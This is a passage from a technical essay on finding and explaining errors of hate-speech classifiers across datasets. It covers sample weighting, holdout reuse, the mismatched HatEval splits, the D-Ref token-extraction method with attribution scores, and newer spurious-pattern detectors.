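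The algorithm needs only the model's predicted labels and confidence scores, not its training data. The user first picks a class for which false positives are harmful, and the algorithm searches only the examples that the model confidently placed in that class. It divides these into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description such as the presence of certain image patches. It has one example from each group labelled, then repeatedly picks the group with the highest score to label from next. The score is the group's average yield of errors so far, minus the cost of labelling, plus a bonus for groups about which little is known. Older results get less weight because a group's yield changes as its errors are found.

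Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on film reviews, sentences labelled as subjective or objective, Amazon reviews, and photographs of cats and dogs. In the photographs, the search soon concentrated on white and brown dogs, which were absent from the training data, and used few labels on white cats. It did better there than random sampling, uncertainty sampling and two methods that chose the images least like the training data. Lakkaraju and colleagues reported cumulative regret, the gap between the rewards the search collected and those an ideal search would have collected. This measure doesn't show how many more errors the search would find with a given number of labels.

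In the most relevant of the four tests, a model trained on Amazon reviews of electronics had to classify reviews of books. The other three tests used gaps that the researchers created by removing training examples. On the Amazon reviews, an existing search rule applied to the same groups did slightly better than the new one. The budget was also generous, at 20% of the examples searched. A platform that can label 300 posts out of a million would have to use much of its budget on the first example from each group.

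The method assumes that confident errors cluster in groups that the available features can describe. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that without such features, no algorithm would do better than a blind search. For hate speech, errors caused by a single word should cluster well, but those caused by irony may not.

Keyword searches can also find errors with little labelling, but they can reintroduce the problem that made the source model unreliable. A diagnostic set built by searching for slurs will show how the model treats slurs, but it may contain very few harmless posts without them.

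### Weighting a chosen sample

A sample chosen to find errors overstates how often the model errs and can misrepresent which errors are common. Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts. The model classifies 8,000 of them with high confidence and gets 5% wrong (400 errors). It classifies the other 2,000 with low confidence and gets 40% wrong (800 errors). The overall error rate is 12%, and a third of the errors are high-confidence.

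The platform labels 100 of the confident posts and 200 of the unsure ones, drawn at random within each group. It can expect 5 errors from the first group and 80 from the second, whereas a random sample of 300 from all posts would contain only 36. But the raw error rate in the chosen sample is 85 out of 300, or 28%, and only 6% of the errors are confident ones, so someone reading through them might conclude that confident mistakes hardly matter.

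Weighting each post by the inverse of its chance of selection repairs both figures. One in 80 of the confident posts was labelled, so each stands for 80 posts, while each unsure post stands for 10. The estimated number of errors is

5 × 80 + 80 × 10 = 1,200

which is 12% of 10,000, and 400 of the 1,200 are confident errors, as they should be.

In this example, the weighted estimate of the overall error rate has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, the same as an estimate from 300 random posts, and the platform gets more than twice as many errors to study. Its estimate of the share of all posts that are confident errors is less precise, with a standard error of 1.7 points against 1.1 for the random sample. That estimate is based on five cases, each with a weight of 80.

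Weighting cannot correct for posts that had no chance of selection. If a platform labels only the posts scored nearest to 50%, it will miss the model's confident errors, and if it labels only the posts the model called hateful, it will miss the false negatives. Weighting also requires known selection probabilities, which are hard to work out for a search like that of Lakkaraju and colleagues, because it adjusts after every label. A platform can avoid both problems by drawing part of the set at random from all posts and using only that part to estimate rates.

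The weights also matter when comparing false positives with the harmless posts the model classified correctly. If the sample is mostly posts the model was unsure about, words typical of those posts will be too frequent in both groups, possibly by different amounts.

### Separate posts for finding and confirming causes

A word picked out because it appeared in many errors will look suspicious on the same posts. Suppose 300 words each occur in ten harmless posts, and the model labels a fifth of harmless posts as hate whatever words they contain. Each word has about a 0.6% chance of six or more false positives among its ten posts, so about two of the 300 will reach that level by luck. On ten new harmless posts, each of those words would be expected to have only two false positives. Statistical tests can correct for the number of words examined, but only if someone has kept track of everything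 they examined, including ideas they dropped after a glance at the data.

The usual safeguard is to divide the labelled posts. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this approach for science in general. Researchers form hypotheses on an exploration set by any method they like, then confirm them on a separate holdout set.

With a small set, this division makes errors easier to miss. As the table above shows, when 600 random posts are split into halves, the chance that an error affecting 1% of posts appears at least three times during exploration falls from 94% to 58%. Labelling in two rounds avoids much of this loss. The first round is a random sample, used entirely to find candidate causes. The second consists of posts chosen to test those candidates. If "women" is a candidate, the platform draws unlabelled posts that contain the word and labels them. Suppose again that 5% of target posts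 are harmless and contain "women", and that 70% of the posts with the word are harmless. Then about 140 labels will yield 100 harmless posts with the word, while a random sample would need about 2,000 labels to yield as many.

The second round should select posts that contain the word, whatever the model predicted for them. If it selected only posts that the model classified as hateful, every harmless post among them would be a false positive, and the false-positive rate would be 100% for any word. The posts must also be new, because those that first raised the suspicion about the word will support it again.

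### What reuse costs

Bose and colleagues used the same 1,000 or so labelled posts for diagnosis, tuning and model selection. They extracted a new list of suspect words after each of six passes through the training data. The settings they list allow 28 or 36 combinations, depending on how they computed attribution scores.

Choosing the best of many versions on one small set makes the winner look better than it is. If a model is right about 70% of the time, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points on 1,000 posts and about 3.2 on 200. If 36 versions were equally good and their measured scores varied independently, the top score would overstate that version's accuracy by about three points on 1,000 posts and about seven on 200. Real versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the exaggeration is normally smaller. Still, it may help explain why Paschalides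 and colleagues found that tuning a decision threshold on 200 texts could lower the score on the test texts.

Bose and colleagues report macro-F1 on both the validation and the test data, which gives some idea of how much this reuse hurt their results. The table compares the uncorrected model with a version trained with integrated gradients to rely less on the extracted words. Each score is the average of five training runs.

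| Source and target | Uncorrected, validation | Uncorrected, test | Corrected, validation | Corrected, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem to HatEval | 59.4 | 52.6 | 59.6 | 53.8 |
| Dynamic to HatEval | 64.7 | 63.3 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| HatEval to Waseem | 65.6 | 67.5 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| Dynamic to Waseem | 61.9 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 60.6 |
| HatEval to Dynamic | 54.7 | 53.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Waseem to Dynamic | 46.9 | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.7 |

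Leaving out the first row, the uncorrected model loses 0.6 points on average between validation and test, while the corrected model gains 0.4. If reuse had caused serious overfitting, the corrected model should have fallen further than the uncorrected one, because it depended on the validation set in more ways. With sets of about 1,000 posts and this number of settings, reuse seems to have done little harm to the choice of model. The test scores don't establish that every word on the list was relevant, because they measure the finished model, which can improve even if some of the words had nothing to do with its errors.

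Much worse results are possible when an analyst reuses a set to select features one at a time. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this on random numbers in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They gave each of 20,000 examples 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half of the examples for training and half as the holdout set. The procedure kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was large enough in both, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its measured accuracy was over 63% on both the training data and the holdout set. The procedure had used the holdout set to choose the features, so the set no longer gave an independent check. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation, which repeats the split in different ways,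 would not have prevented this.

The proposed algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst asks for an average, such as the accuracy of a classifier. If the averages on the training and holdout sets are close, the algorithm returns the training average, which the analyst could already compute. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The analyst thus learns too little about the holdout examples to fit a hypothesis to them. In the experiment with random numbers, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. In a second experiment, where 20 features did predict the label, the procedure still found a good classifier.

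The number of questions that Thresholdout can safely answer may grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided few of them use any of the budget. But a diagnostic set is too small for the mathematical guarantee. For 100 questions, a tolerance of ten percentage points, 95% confidence and the smallest possible budget, the theorem's formula requires about 1.4 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the values from the proof for direct use, and their experiments used looser settings and 10,000 holdout examples. For a platform with a few hundred labels, it is simpler to label some new posts whenever a conclusion needs confirming.

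### When the validation split differs from the test split

All these calculations assume that the labelled posts come from the distribution the model will be used on. HatEval's English validation and test splits don't meet this assumption. In the table above, the uncorrected model trained on Waseem scores 59.4 on the validation split but 52.6 on the test split. Sampling error in splits of 1,000 and 3,000 tweets would typically account for about two points of that 6.8-point fall.

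The HatEval splits differ in how certain phrases relate to hate. Stappen and colleagues noticed that 80% of their baseline's false positives contained at least one of a few recurring phrases, so they counted how often tweets with each phrase were hateful.

| Phrase | Hateful in training and validation data | Hateful in test data |
|---|---|---|
| "build the wall" or "build that wall" | 97% | 35% |
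| "MAGA" ("make America great again") | 88% | 29% |
| "illegal aliens" | 89% | 33% |
| "bitch" | 79% | 46% |

*Towards Interpretable Multilingual Detection of Hate Speech against Immigrants and Women* reports a separate count with nearly the same results. Of the tweets with wall hashtags, 98% are hateful in the training and validation data and 35% in the test data. For tweets with "bitch", the figures are 78% and 43%. About 42% of all tweets in each part are hateful, so a phrase about the wall is an almost certain sign of hate in the training and validation data but makes hate slightly less likely than average in the test data. A model that learned the first relation will produce false positives on the test data. Stappen and colleagues' baseline labelled about 92% of the test tweets as hate, calculated from its precision and recall.

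Suppose someone uses the validation split to diagnose a model that treats "build the wall" as hateful. In 100 validation tweets with the phrase, they would find about three false positives and have no reason to suspect the model. In 100 test tweets with the phrase, they would find about 65. Labelling more validation tweets would only give a more precise estimate of the validation rate, which is far below the test rate.

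Two groups of researchers pooled the splits and divided them again. *Automated Detection of Cyberbullying Against Women and Immigrants and Cross-domain Adaptability* (2020) reports that F1 on the competition's second task, which concerned the target and aggressiveness of hateful tweets, rose from 0.62 to 0.75 after a random re-split. Stappen and colleagues balanced the new splits by phrase and label. The F1 of one BERT-based system rose from 60.6 to 69.0 and a simpler classifier's from 59.8 to 65.4, though two of their other models did slightly worse. If these scores are for the hate class alone, as they seem to be, a classifier that labelled every tweet as hate would get about 59, and most of their models were barely better than that on the original split.

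Nobody has fully explained why the splits differ. Stappen and colleagues speculate that the organisers collected the test tweets separately or by other criteria. Basile and colleagues partly confirm this: most of the training tweets about women came from an earlier collection made for two competitions on misogyny. But they collected the tweets about immigrants for both splits mainly between July and September 2018, and the phrases about immigration changed the most. Overall, 92% of tweets with those phrases were hateful in the training set, compared with 34% in the test set. Redividing the data makes the splits alike but doesn't show whether the tweets or the annotators' decisions had changed.

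The model that Bose and colleagues trained on Dynamic fell by only 1.4 points between the same two HatEval splits, so the test tweets can't simply be harder for every model. Perhaps the model trained on Waseem depended more on words such as "bitch", but Bose and colleagues did not test this. Their model trained on HatEval itself scored 43.3 on the test split, close to the competition average of 44.8, so its poor result is not specific to how they trained it. They don't report its validation score, so we can't tell how far it fell. The overall scores also don't show which kind of error increased. *LT3 at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Bauwelinck, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) reports a considerable drop in recall on the test set, while Stappen and colleagues' baseline kept a high recall for hate and lost precision. These results would be consistent if the LT3 paper averages recall over both classes,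 because a model that labels nearly every tweet hateful has low recall for harmless ones.

Unlike researchers shuffling a finished dataset, a platform cannot include future posts in its sample. It can draw the diagnostic set from its most recent posts, have them labelled under its current rules, and use later posts for confirmation. Ten labelled tweets containing "build the wall" would be enough to reveal a change as large as HatEval's. Ten such tweets from the test split would contain about three or four hateful ones, which would be almost impossible if 97% of tweets with the phrase were still hateful.

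## Extracting the words behind the errors

A source model that scores close to chance on the target makes several hundred errors on a diagnostic set of 1,000 posts. Someone could read them all and note which words recur, but would still have to guess which of those words influenced the model. Bose and colleagues automated the search for these words with Dynamic Model Refinement (D-Ref). After each *epoch* (a full pass through the training data), D-Ref lists the tokens that seem to have caused errors on the diagnostic set. During the next epoch, it trains the model to rely on them less. The listing step can also be used alone for diagnosis. It requires the source training posts, the labelled target posts and an attribution score for every token in both.

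### Three ways to score a token

D-Ref can use any attribution method, and Bose and colleagues tried three. The cheapest uses BERT's *attention weights*, which set how much each token contributes when the model combines information from the whole post. A large weight doesn't guarantee influence, because the information may make no difference to the answer. *Scaled attention* therefore multiplies each weight αᵢ by its gradient, which measures how fast the prediction ŷ changes as the weight changes:

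score of token i = αᵢ × ∂ŷ/∂αᵢ

Suppose "the" has an attention weight of 0.6 and a gradient of 0.1, while "women" has a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of 0.9. Multiplying weight by gradient gives "the" a score of 0.06 and "women" a higher score of 0.18. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers and found many cases where rankings that used gradients predicted the effect better than rankings by weight alone.

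The second method is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + s(x − b))/∂xᵢ ds

Here F is the model's output, x is the real input, b is a blank input, and s goes from 0 to 1 along the straight line between b and x. For text, x contains the numbers that represent each token, and b has zeros in their place. A token's score is the sum of the results for its numbers.

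An example shows why the method uses the whole line and not only the gradient at the real input. Suppose a classifier's hate score is F = min(1, x₁ + x₂), where x₁ is 1 if a post contains "women" and x₂ is 1 if it contains "sports". A harmless post with both words gets the maximum score of 1. Deleting either word leaves the score at 1, and the gradient there is zero, so neither word appears to matter by either check. Along the line from the blank input, however, F rises steadily over the first half and then stays flat. Each word therefore has a gradient of 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, which gives it a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the output for the post and the output for the blank input. Integrated gradients always have this property, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

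The third method, DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*), also compares the real input with a blank one, but in a single step. The function F can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Between the blank input and the real one, the value in brackets falls by 2 (from 1 to −1), while the ReLU's output falls by 1 (from 1 to 0). DeepLIFT therefore multiplies each word's change of 1 by a half, so each word again scores 0.5.

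The two methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with the same output for every input can get different DeepLIFT scores if they calculate that output differently internally. Both methods can also misplace the credit when a model's output depends on two words appearing together. With F = min(x₁, x₂), x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the output depends on both inputs, but integrated gradients assign all the credit to x₁, the smaller input. DeepLIFT's basic rule does the same, though Shrikumar and colleagues offer another rule for such cases. A classifier that reacts to "women" only when "sports" is nearby could appear to react to just one of the words.

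The methods differ greatly in how long they take. An ordinary training epoch on Waseem took Bose and colleagues 2 minutes. With D-Ref, it took about 3.5 minutes using scaled attention, 9 using DeepLIFT and 19 using integrated gradients.

### From scores to a list of tokens

The extraction has five steps, which D-Ref repeats after each of six epochs:

1. Score every token in every source training post by its contribution to the class that the model predicts. Convert each score to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ), where a is the raw score.
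2. Average each token's scores separately over posts predicted as hate and posts predicted as non-hate. Leave out rare tokens and stop words (very common words such as "the"), and keep the 500 tokens with the highest averages for each class.
3. Run the model on the diagnostic set. In each post, take the k% of tokens with the highest scores.
4. Collect these top tokens from the false positives. Remove any that are also top tokens in true positives, which are hateful posts the model correctly labelled. Keep only those among the 500 hate tokens from step 2.
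5. Do the same for false negatives, this time removing the top tokens of true negatives (harmless posts the model correctly labelled) and keeping only those among the 500 non-hate tokens.

The average in step 2 is Equation 1 of the paper. For token t and class c, it is

G(t, c) = Σⱼ 1[ŷⱼ = c] × Aⱼ(t) / Σⱼ 1[ŷⱼ = c] × nⱼ(t)

The sums run over all source posts j. The bracket 1[ŷⱼ = c] equals 1 if the model predicts class c for post j and 0 otherwise, nⱼ(t) is the number of times t occurs in the post, and Aⱼ(t) is the sum of t's converted scores in that post. The equation uses the predicted class because it is meant to describe what the model does, whether or not the model is right. The equation measures average strength, so a token that occurs 50 times can rank above one that occurs 5,000 times.

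The sigmoid limits the effect of extreme scores. A token with raw scores of 5 and −1 has a higher raw average than one that scores 1 both times. After conversion, their averages are 0.63 and 0.73, so the order reverses.

Bose and colleagues tried k = 10, 20, 30 and 40 and kept the value that gave the best macro-F1 on the diagnostic set. Because they chose k for the corrected model's performance, it may not produce the most accurate list of misleading words.

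### Six invented posts

Suppose the source corpus contains many attacks on women and very few on ethnic groups. The table gives six target posts of five tokens each, with a score for each token's contribution to the predicted class. The posts and scores are invented. Setting k to 40% selects the two highest-scoring tokens in each post.

| Post | True label | Prediction | Top two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
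| 1. Our female team won today | Non-hate | Hate | female (2.1), team (1.2) |
| 2. Women deserve equal pay everywhere | Non-hate | Hate | women (1.9), equal (1.1) |
| 3. Nobody deserves abuse for voting | Non-hate | Hate | abuse (1.7), voting (0.6) |
| 4. Women must never drive here | Hate | Hate | drive (1.5), women (1.3) |
| 5. Chinese families should leave town | Hate | Non-hate | Chinese (1.6), families (0.9) |
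| 6. Two families share our garden | Non-hate | Non-hate | families (1.4), garden (1.1) |

The source ranking comes first. Suppose "female" occurs three times in source posts that the model labels as hate, with raw scores of 2.2, 1.4 and 0.8. The sigmoid turns these into 0.90, 0.80 and 0.69, which average 0.80. "Team" has raw scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.3, so its average after the sigmoid is only 0.49. Suppose the same calculation for every token puts "women", "female", "drive" and "abuse" on the hate list, but not "team", "equal" or "voting". It puts "Chinese", "families" and "garden" on the non-hate list.

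Posts 1 to 3 are false positives, and their top tokens are "female", "team", "women", "equal", "abuse" and "voting". Post 4 is a true positive with top tokens "drive" and "women", so it removes "women". Of the other five tokens, only "female" and "abuse" are on the hate list, so they are the final candidates for false positives. Post 5 is a false negative and supplies "Chinese" and "families". Post 6, a true negative, removes "families". "Chinese" is on the non-hate list, so it is the final candidate for false negatives.

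"Female" and "Chinese" are good candidates for words the classifier learned wrongly, given how the source corpus was described. "Abuse" is doubtful, because it may be a useful warning sign that the model failed to read in context. "Women" should probably have stayed on the list, because although it helped the model classify post 4 correctly, it also misled the model about post 2. Nothing on the list now explains the error on post 2, since both of that post's top tokens were removed.

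With k at 20%, each post supplies only one token. Post 4 then supplies "drive" but not "women", so "women" returns to the list. Raising k adds tokens from the errors but also removes more tokens through the correct predictions, so the list can become longer or shorter.

### What the filters wrongly drop or keep

Taking the top k% of tokens excludes those the model hardly used. But the cut-off is relative to the other tokens in the post, so every error yields candidates, even when no single token had much influence.

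The comparison with true positives protects useful signals, since an insult may mislead the model in one harmless post and still be a good indicator of hate in general. However, the published formula does not account for how often a token appears in either group. A token prominent in 60 false positives and one true positive is dropped from the list of misleading tokens, while a token prominent in one false positive and no true positives stays on it.

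This rule also becomes stricter as the diagnostic set grows. Suppose 1% of target posts are true positives with "women" among their top tokens. A set of 100 posts has a 37% chance of containing none of them, in which case "women" can stay on the list. For a set of 1,000, the chance is about 0.004%. Labelling more posts therefore tends to remove the most common unstable words, which a diagnostician most needs to find.

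D-Ref's comparison also differs from the one that the theory of Bao and colleagues supports, which is between errors and correct predictions with the same true label. D-Ref compares false positives with true positives, which have the same prediction but different true labels. Words typical of harmless posts can therefore survive this step, although the list of 500 hate tokens should remove most of them. D-Ref does not check whether harmless posts with a given word are misclassified more often than harmless posts without it, and it does not compare error rates between source and target.

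The list of 500 tokens excludes words that mattered in one target post but that the model doesn't generally use as signs of the class. It also excludes anything rare in the source. D-Ref can't represent phrases. Bose and colleagues split hashtags into words, so "#buildthewall" becomes "build", "the" and "wall". If the model had learned to treat the whole phrase as hateful, the list could include only single words from it, such as "build" or "wall".

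False negatives are harder to explain this way. A model may miss a hateful post because it never learned the hateful word in it. In that case no token misled the model, but the procedure still collects the tokens that contributed most to the non-hate prediction, which may be ordinary words.

### The published lists

Bose and colleagues published their lists for two source corpora, HatEval and Waseem, using Dynamic as the target and integrated gradients as the attribution method. The table shows how often some of the tokens appear over the six epochs.

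| Token | Suspected of causing | Lists with HatEval as source | Lists with Waseem as source |
|---|---|---|---|
| feminist | False positives | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| females | False positives | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| genocide | False positives | 2 of 6 | none |
| hitler | False negatives | 4 of 6 | none |
| chinese | False negatives | none | 5 of 6 |
| lesbian | False negatives | none | 4 of 6 |

The first two rows fit the many attacks on women in both source corpora, and "chinese" fits the loss of most of Waseem's racist tweets. The model trained on HatEval labelled a harmless test post about cancer among "young females" as hate, the kind of error to expect from the lists.

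"Women", however, is missing from every false-positive list for both sources, although the paper opens with "Women are goddesses" as one of two examples of a spurious correlation. The comparison with true positives may be the reason. Women are among the most frequent targets of hate in Dynamic, so the diagnostic set probably contains hateful posts that the model correctly flagged with "women" among the top tokens. "Females" is a less common word and would be among the top tokens in fewer such posts. Bose and colleagues don't discuss the omission.

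Other entries are harder to interpret. The word "genocide" apparently misled a model in "Genocide is never ok", but a call for genocide is hateful, so the word may still be useful in context. The same is true of "kill", "destroy" and "vile", which are also on the HatEval lists. "Hitler" may be there because HatEval is about women and immigrants, and tweets that mention him could be mostly harmless in that corpus. Counting those tweets would test this explanation. "Illegal" appears twice as a suspected cause of false negatives, so the model must have treated it as a sign of non-hate. This is odd because "illegal aliens" strongly indicated hate in Stappen and colleagues' count of HatEval's training and validation tweets. After the first epoch, "bloody" is suspected of causing both false positives and false negatives. Some of the words suspected of causing false negatives, such as "typically",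 "referring" and "participate", have no obvious connection to hate or its absence.

A few entries are only pieces of words. BERT splits words outside its vocabulary into pieces and marks every piece after the first with "##". The Waseem lists include "##ists", "##nt" and "##ots", and a reader can't tell which words they came from. "Rap" has no "##", so it could be the music or the beginning of a longer word.

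The lists change a lot from one epoch to the next. With HatEval as the source, D-Ref flagged 56 different tokens as suspected causes of false positives, and 37 of them are on only one epoch's list. The fifth list has 16 tokens, only two of which were on the fourth. Some change is intended, because D-Ref penalises the tokens on each list during the next epoch, and a token should drop off once the model relies on it less. *Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection* (Bose, Aletras and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same team, adds that one epoch may not be enough to weaken a token's influence and that the model may learn new patterns as training continues.

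A token that keeps reappearing may therefore be one that the penalty failed to weaken, so six appearances are not independent confirmations. Only the first list describes a model that D-Ref has not yet altered, and that model has made only one pass through the training data. To diagnose the model in use, it would be better to finish ordinary training and then extract one list.

Nobody has measured what share of the extracted tokens was misleading. Bose and colleagues support the lists with the corrected model's better scores and a few test posts it classified correctly, but both could occur even if many of the tokens were irrelevant. They could have compared how strongly each token was associated with hate in the two domains, though many tokens would appear too rarely in about 1,000 target posts to give a clear answer.

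### Fixed lists of group names

Before D-Ref, researchers usually wrote the list by hand. Liu and Avci (2019) compiled names of groups that are often targets of hate. Kennedy and colleagues (2020) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the source corpus and picked out the group names among its most influential words. Both then trained a model to give these names less importance. Both methods rest on the judgement that merely mentioning a group shouldn't make a post hateful, and making that judgement requires no target data.

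The combined list that Bose and colleagues used for comparison has 67 different terms. It includes "women", "woman" and "female" but not "females" or "feminist", the two most persistent false-positive tokens in D-Ref's lists. The fixed list contains the word that D-Ref misses, but only two of the 56 tokens that D-Ref flagged with HatEval as the source, "race" and "africans". The small overlap could reflect a strength of D-Ref or mean that many of its tokens are irrelevant, and the overlap alone can't show which.

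A list of group names also leaves out topics such as football. Wiegand and colleagues, as cited in the follow-up, found that neutral words such as "football" and "commentator" are associated with hate in Waseem because many of its sexist tweets are about women in sport. Such lists can also become outdated as new terms appear, and some entries are ambiguous. The combined list includes "straight", "old" and "blind", which all have common uses that don't refer to a group of people.

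### Comparing word frequencies between domains

Another way to build a list is to look for words more common in one domain than the other. For comparison, Bose and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which flags a source word if the difference in its frequency between the two domains is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The test uses neither the labels nor the model, so it can flag words that have no effect on predictions.

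A test that compares how often words occur in the source and target can miss unstable words. Suppose "mkr" occurs in 5% of source posts and no target posts, while "women" occurs in 10% of posts in both. If 80% of the source posts with "women" are hateful but only 30% of the target posts with it are, "women" is highly unstable. The test would miss "women" but flag "mkr", which can do no harm in the target because it never occurs there.

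In the follow-up, Bose and colleagues combined frequency with attribution. They trained a simple classifier to tell source posts from unlabelled target posts and took the 750 words that most strongly indicated the source. They kept those that were also among the 250 tokens with the highest attribution scores for hate or non-hate, which ties the list to the model's behaviour. They didn't use target labels to build the list, but they did use a small labelled target set to choose settings. With Waseem as the source and HatEval as the target, the lists include "sports", "football", "commentary" and "gaming", which fit the topics of Waseem's sexist tweets. They also include "furniture", "museum" and "november".

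Word fragments are much more common in these lists than in D-Ref's. In the first list with Dynamic as the source and Waseem as the target, 10 of the 20 entries are fragments, such as "##ware", "##tier" and "##wear". The classifier that separates the domains works with whole words, which the researchers then split into BERT's pieces. A penalty meant for one rare word can therefore affect all the other words that share a piece with it.

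The follow-up also acknowledges that the extracted terms are likely to be rare in the target, and that the words whose importance fell in its example posts may not be on its lists. A method that selects words typical of the source can't be expected to find a word that is common in both domains but relates differently to the label in each. Finding such a word requires target labels, which is the main reason for a diagnostic set.

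### How training changes a word's neighbours

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, looked for suspect words inside the model instead of in its errors. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar lists. The researchers gave tokens one at a time to RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and recorded which other tokens had the most similar representations, both before and after training the model on a labelled task.

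One experiment used Amazon reviews selected so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. Before training, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music". After training, they included "disappointing" and "flawed", as if "movie" were itself a negative word.

To measure the change, Chew and colleagues defined a spurious score:

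score = (1/K) × Σᵢ |f*(before,ᵢ) − f*(after,ᵢ)|

Here before,ᵢ and after,ᵢ are a token's i-th nearest neighbours before and after training, f* is the positive-class probability a reference model gives that neighbour, and K is 100. "Movie" scored 67.4 (apparently in percentage points) after training on the selected reviews but 0.09 after training on a random sample. "Film", which the researchers had not tied to either label, scored 0.03 in both cases.

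This can also happen without a planted correlation. In Jigsaw, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, 94% of the comments containing "Canada" had the same label. The word's neighbours changed from "Spain" and "Australia" to words such as "hypocrisy" and "ridiculous".

Chew and colleagues also did the check that Bose and colleagues left out. They asked three people to judge whether the highest-scoring tokens in unaltered datasets were spurious. By majority vote, 50% to 60% of the top 10 tokens were spurious, depending on the dataset, as were 40% to 53% of the top 50. An earlier method that compared attributions across several datasets reached 32% to 40% on film reviews. These figures come from different methods and tasks, but D-Ref's lists probably don't contain a much higher share of spurious tokens, since they include tokens based on a single error.

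The judgements have their own limits. In the film reviews, the confirmed tokens include "not" and "problem", which can matter to the meaning of a review. Outside the planted experiments, the researchers had no unbiased reference model, so they used the possibly biased model to score its own neighbours. The analysis also does not show which words cause errors in a particular target domain. A neutral word that the model has learned to treat as an insult may still go with the same label there and cause few errors.

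### Methods from 2026

Newer methods look for patterns that a single token can't express. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read unlabelled training examples, suggest surface patterns, and write each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text. These programs can test for a text's length or its number of second-person pronouns, as well as for particular words. A statistical filter then kept the patterns that were associated with a label in one part of the training data and again in another.

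Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on CivilComments, a set of online comments with labels for toxicity and for mentions of eight groups. Without using the group labels, UNMASK produced ten final patterns that covered six of the eight groups. It found no pattern for the other two, male and female, so it would have missed words like "females" and "women". Ranking single tokens by how strongly they were associated with a label produced ten insults and no group names.

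A pattern in the training data does not always affect the model. In one of their datasets, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Examples with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second had ten times higher odds of having one particular label than other examples did, but neither of the two models tested relied on this pattern.

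UNMASK's first check on the model would suit a diagnostic set. It takes examples that don't have the label associated with the pattern, and compares how often the model predicts that label when the pattern is present and when it is absent. For hate speech, this means comparing the false-positive rate on harmless posts that contain "females" with the rate on harmless posts that don't. This test would keep a word that is prominent in 60 false positives and one true positive. Ravuru and Srivastava ran it on training data, but it could also be run on labelled target posts.

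*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni, 2026) uses neither target labels nor the classifier's errors. During training, its method flags the quarter of tokens with the largest attribution scores in each text as potentially spurious. This is similar to D-Ref's step 3 with k at 25% and no later filters, so it must flag many useful words along with the misleading ones. The researchers also tried flagging random tokens, a control missing from the D-Ref paper's comparisons. On the hardest transfer, from reviews to tweets, the gap between source and target F1 was 0.244 with attribution and 0.261 with random tokens. This advantage is small, since results varied by 0.015 to 0.020 between training runs. On three easier transfers there was almost no difference.

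Harkare and colleagues first tried to predict the gap from how much average attributions changed between domains. They tested three versions of this measure and none worked, with correlations with the gap of 0.21, 0.04 and 0.007. They explain that the words two domains share are mostly general sentiment words such as "great", whose attributions hardly change, while the misleading words tend to occur in only one domain. Changes in attribution therefore seem to be a poor substitute for errors on labelled target posts.

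*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses attribution to choose which words to change in a large language model's input, then checks whether the prediction stays the same when it should. The failures include heavy reliance on names and topical keywords, similar to the errors of the smaller classifiers.

Attribution by gradients or attention requires access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell language models usually don't give. An outsider can still replace words and see how the output changes. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) changed only the name of the group under attack in hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, using seven groups. This changed the classification of 10.5% of the templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average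 of their accuracies on hateful and harmless texts) of at least 95% on HateCheck, so the problem was barely visible in the overall scores. But replacing group names can only reveal errors that depend on group names, so it would not have found "football".

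## Grouping errors that no single word explains

The model that labelled "Genocide is never ok" as hateful erred by ignoring "never", since "genocide" is a reasonable warning sign. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) attribute false positives on group names such as "gay" to a similar failure, in which the classifiers had not learned which contexts make the use of a name hateful. A list of words can't describe this failure, because the same words occur in posts that the model classifies correctly.

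Quotation causes the same difficulty. A post that repeats an insult to condemn it may share its most prominent word with posts that use the insult as an attack, and D-Ref may then drop that word from its list of suspect words. Irony may leave no suspect word at all, since a sneer such as "Another brilliant female driver" is worded as praise. Other errors depend on a combination of words, as when a model accepts "she" and "destroyed" separately but flags "She destroyed them in straight sets". Images contain no words to list, and a classifier that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them will fail on a duck in a forest.

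The errors in each of these cases still share a property that a person could describe. An *error slice* is a group of examples that share such a property and on which the model errs unusually often. People can look for error slices by reading the errors or using software to group them.

### Reading the errors by hand

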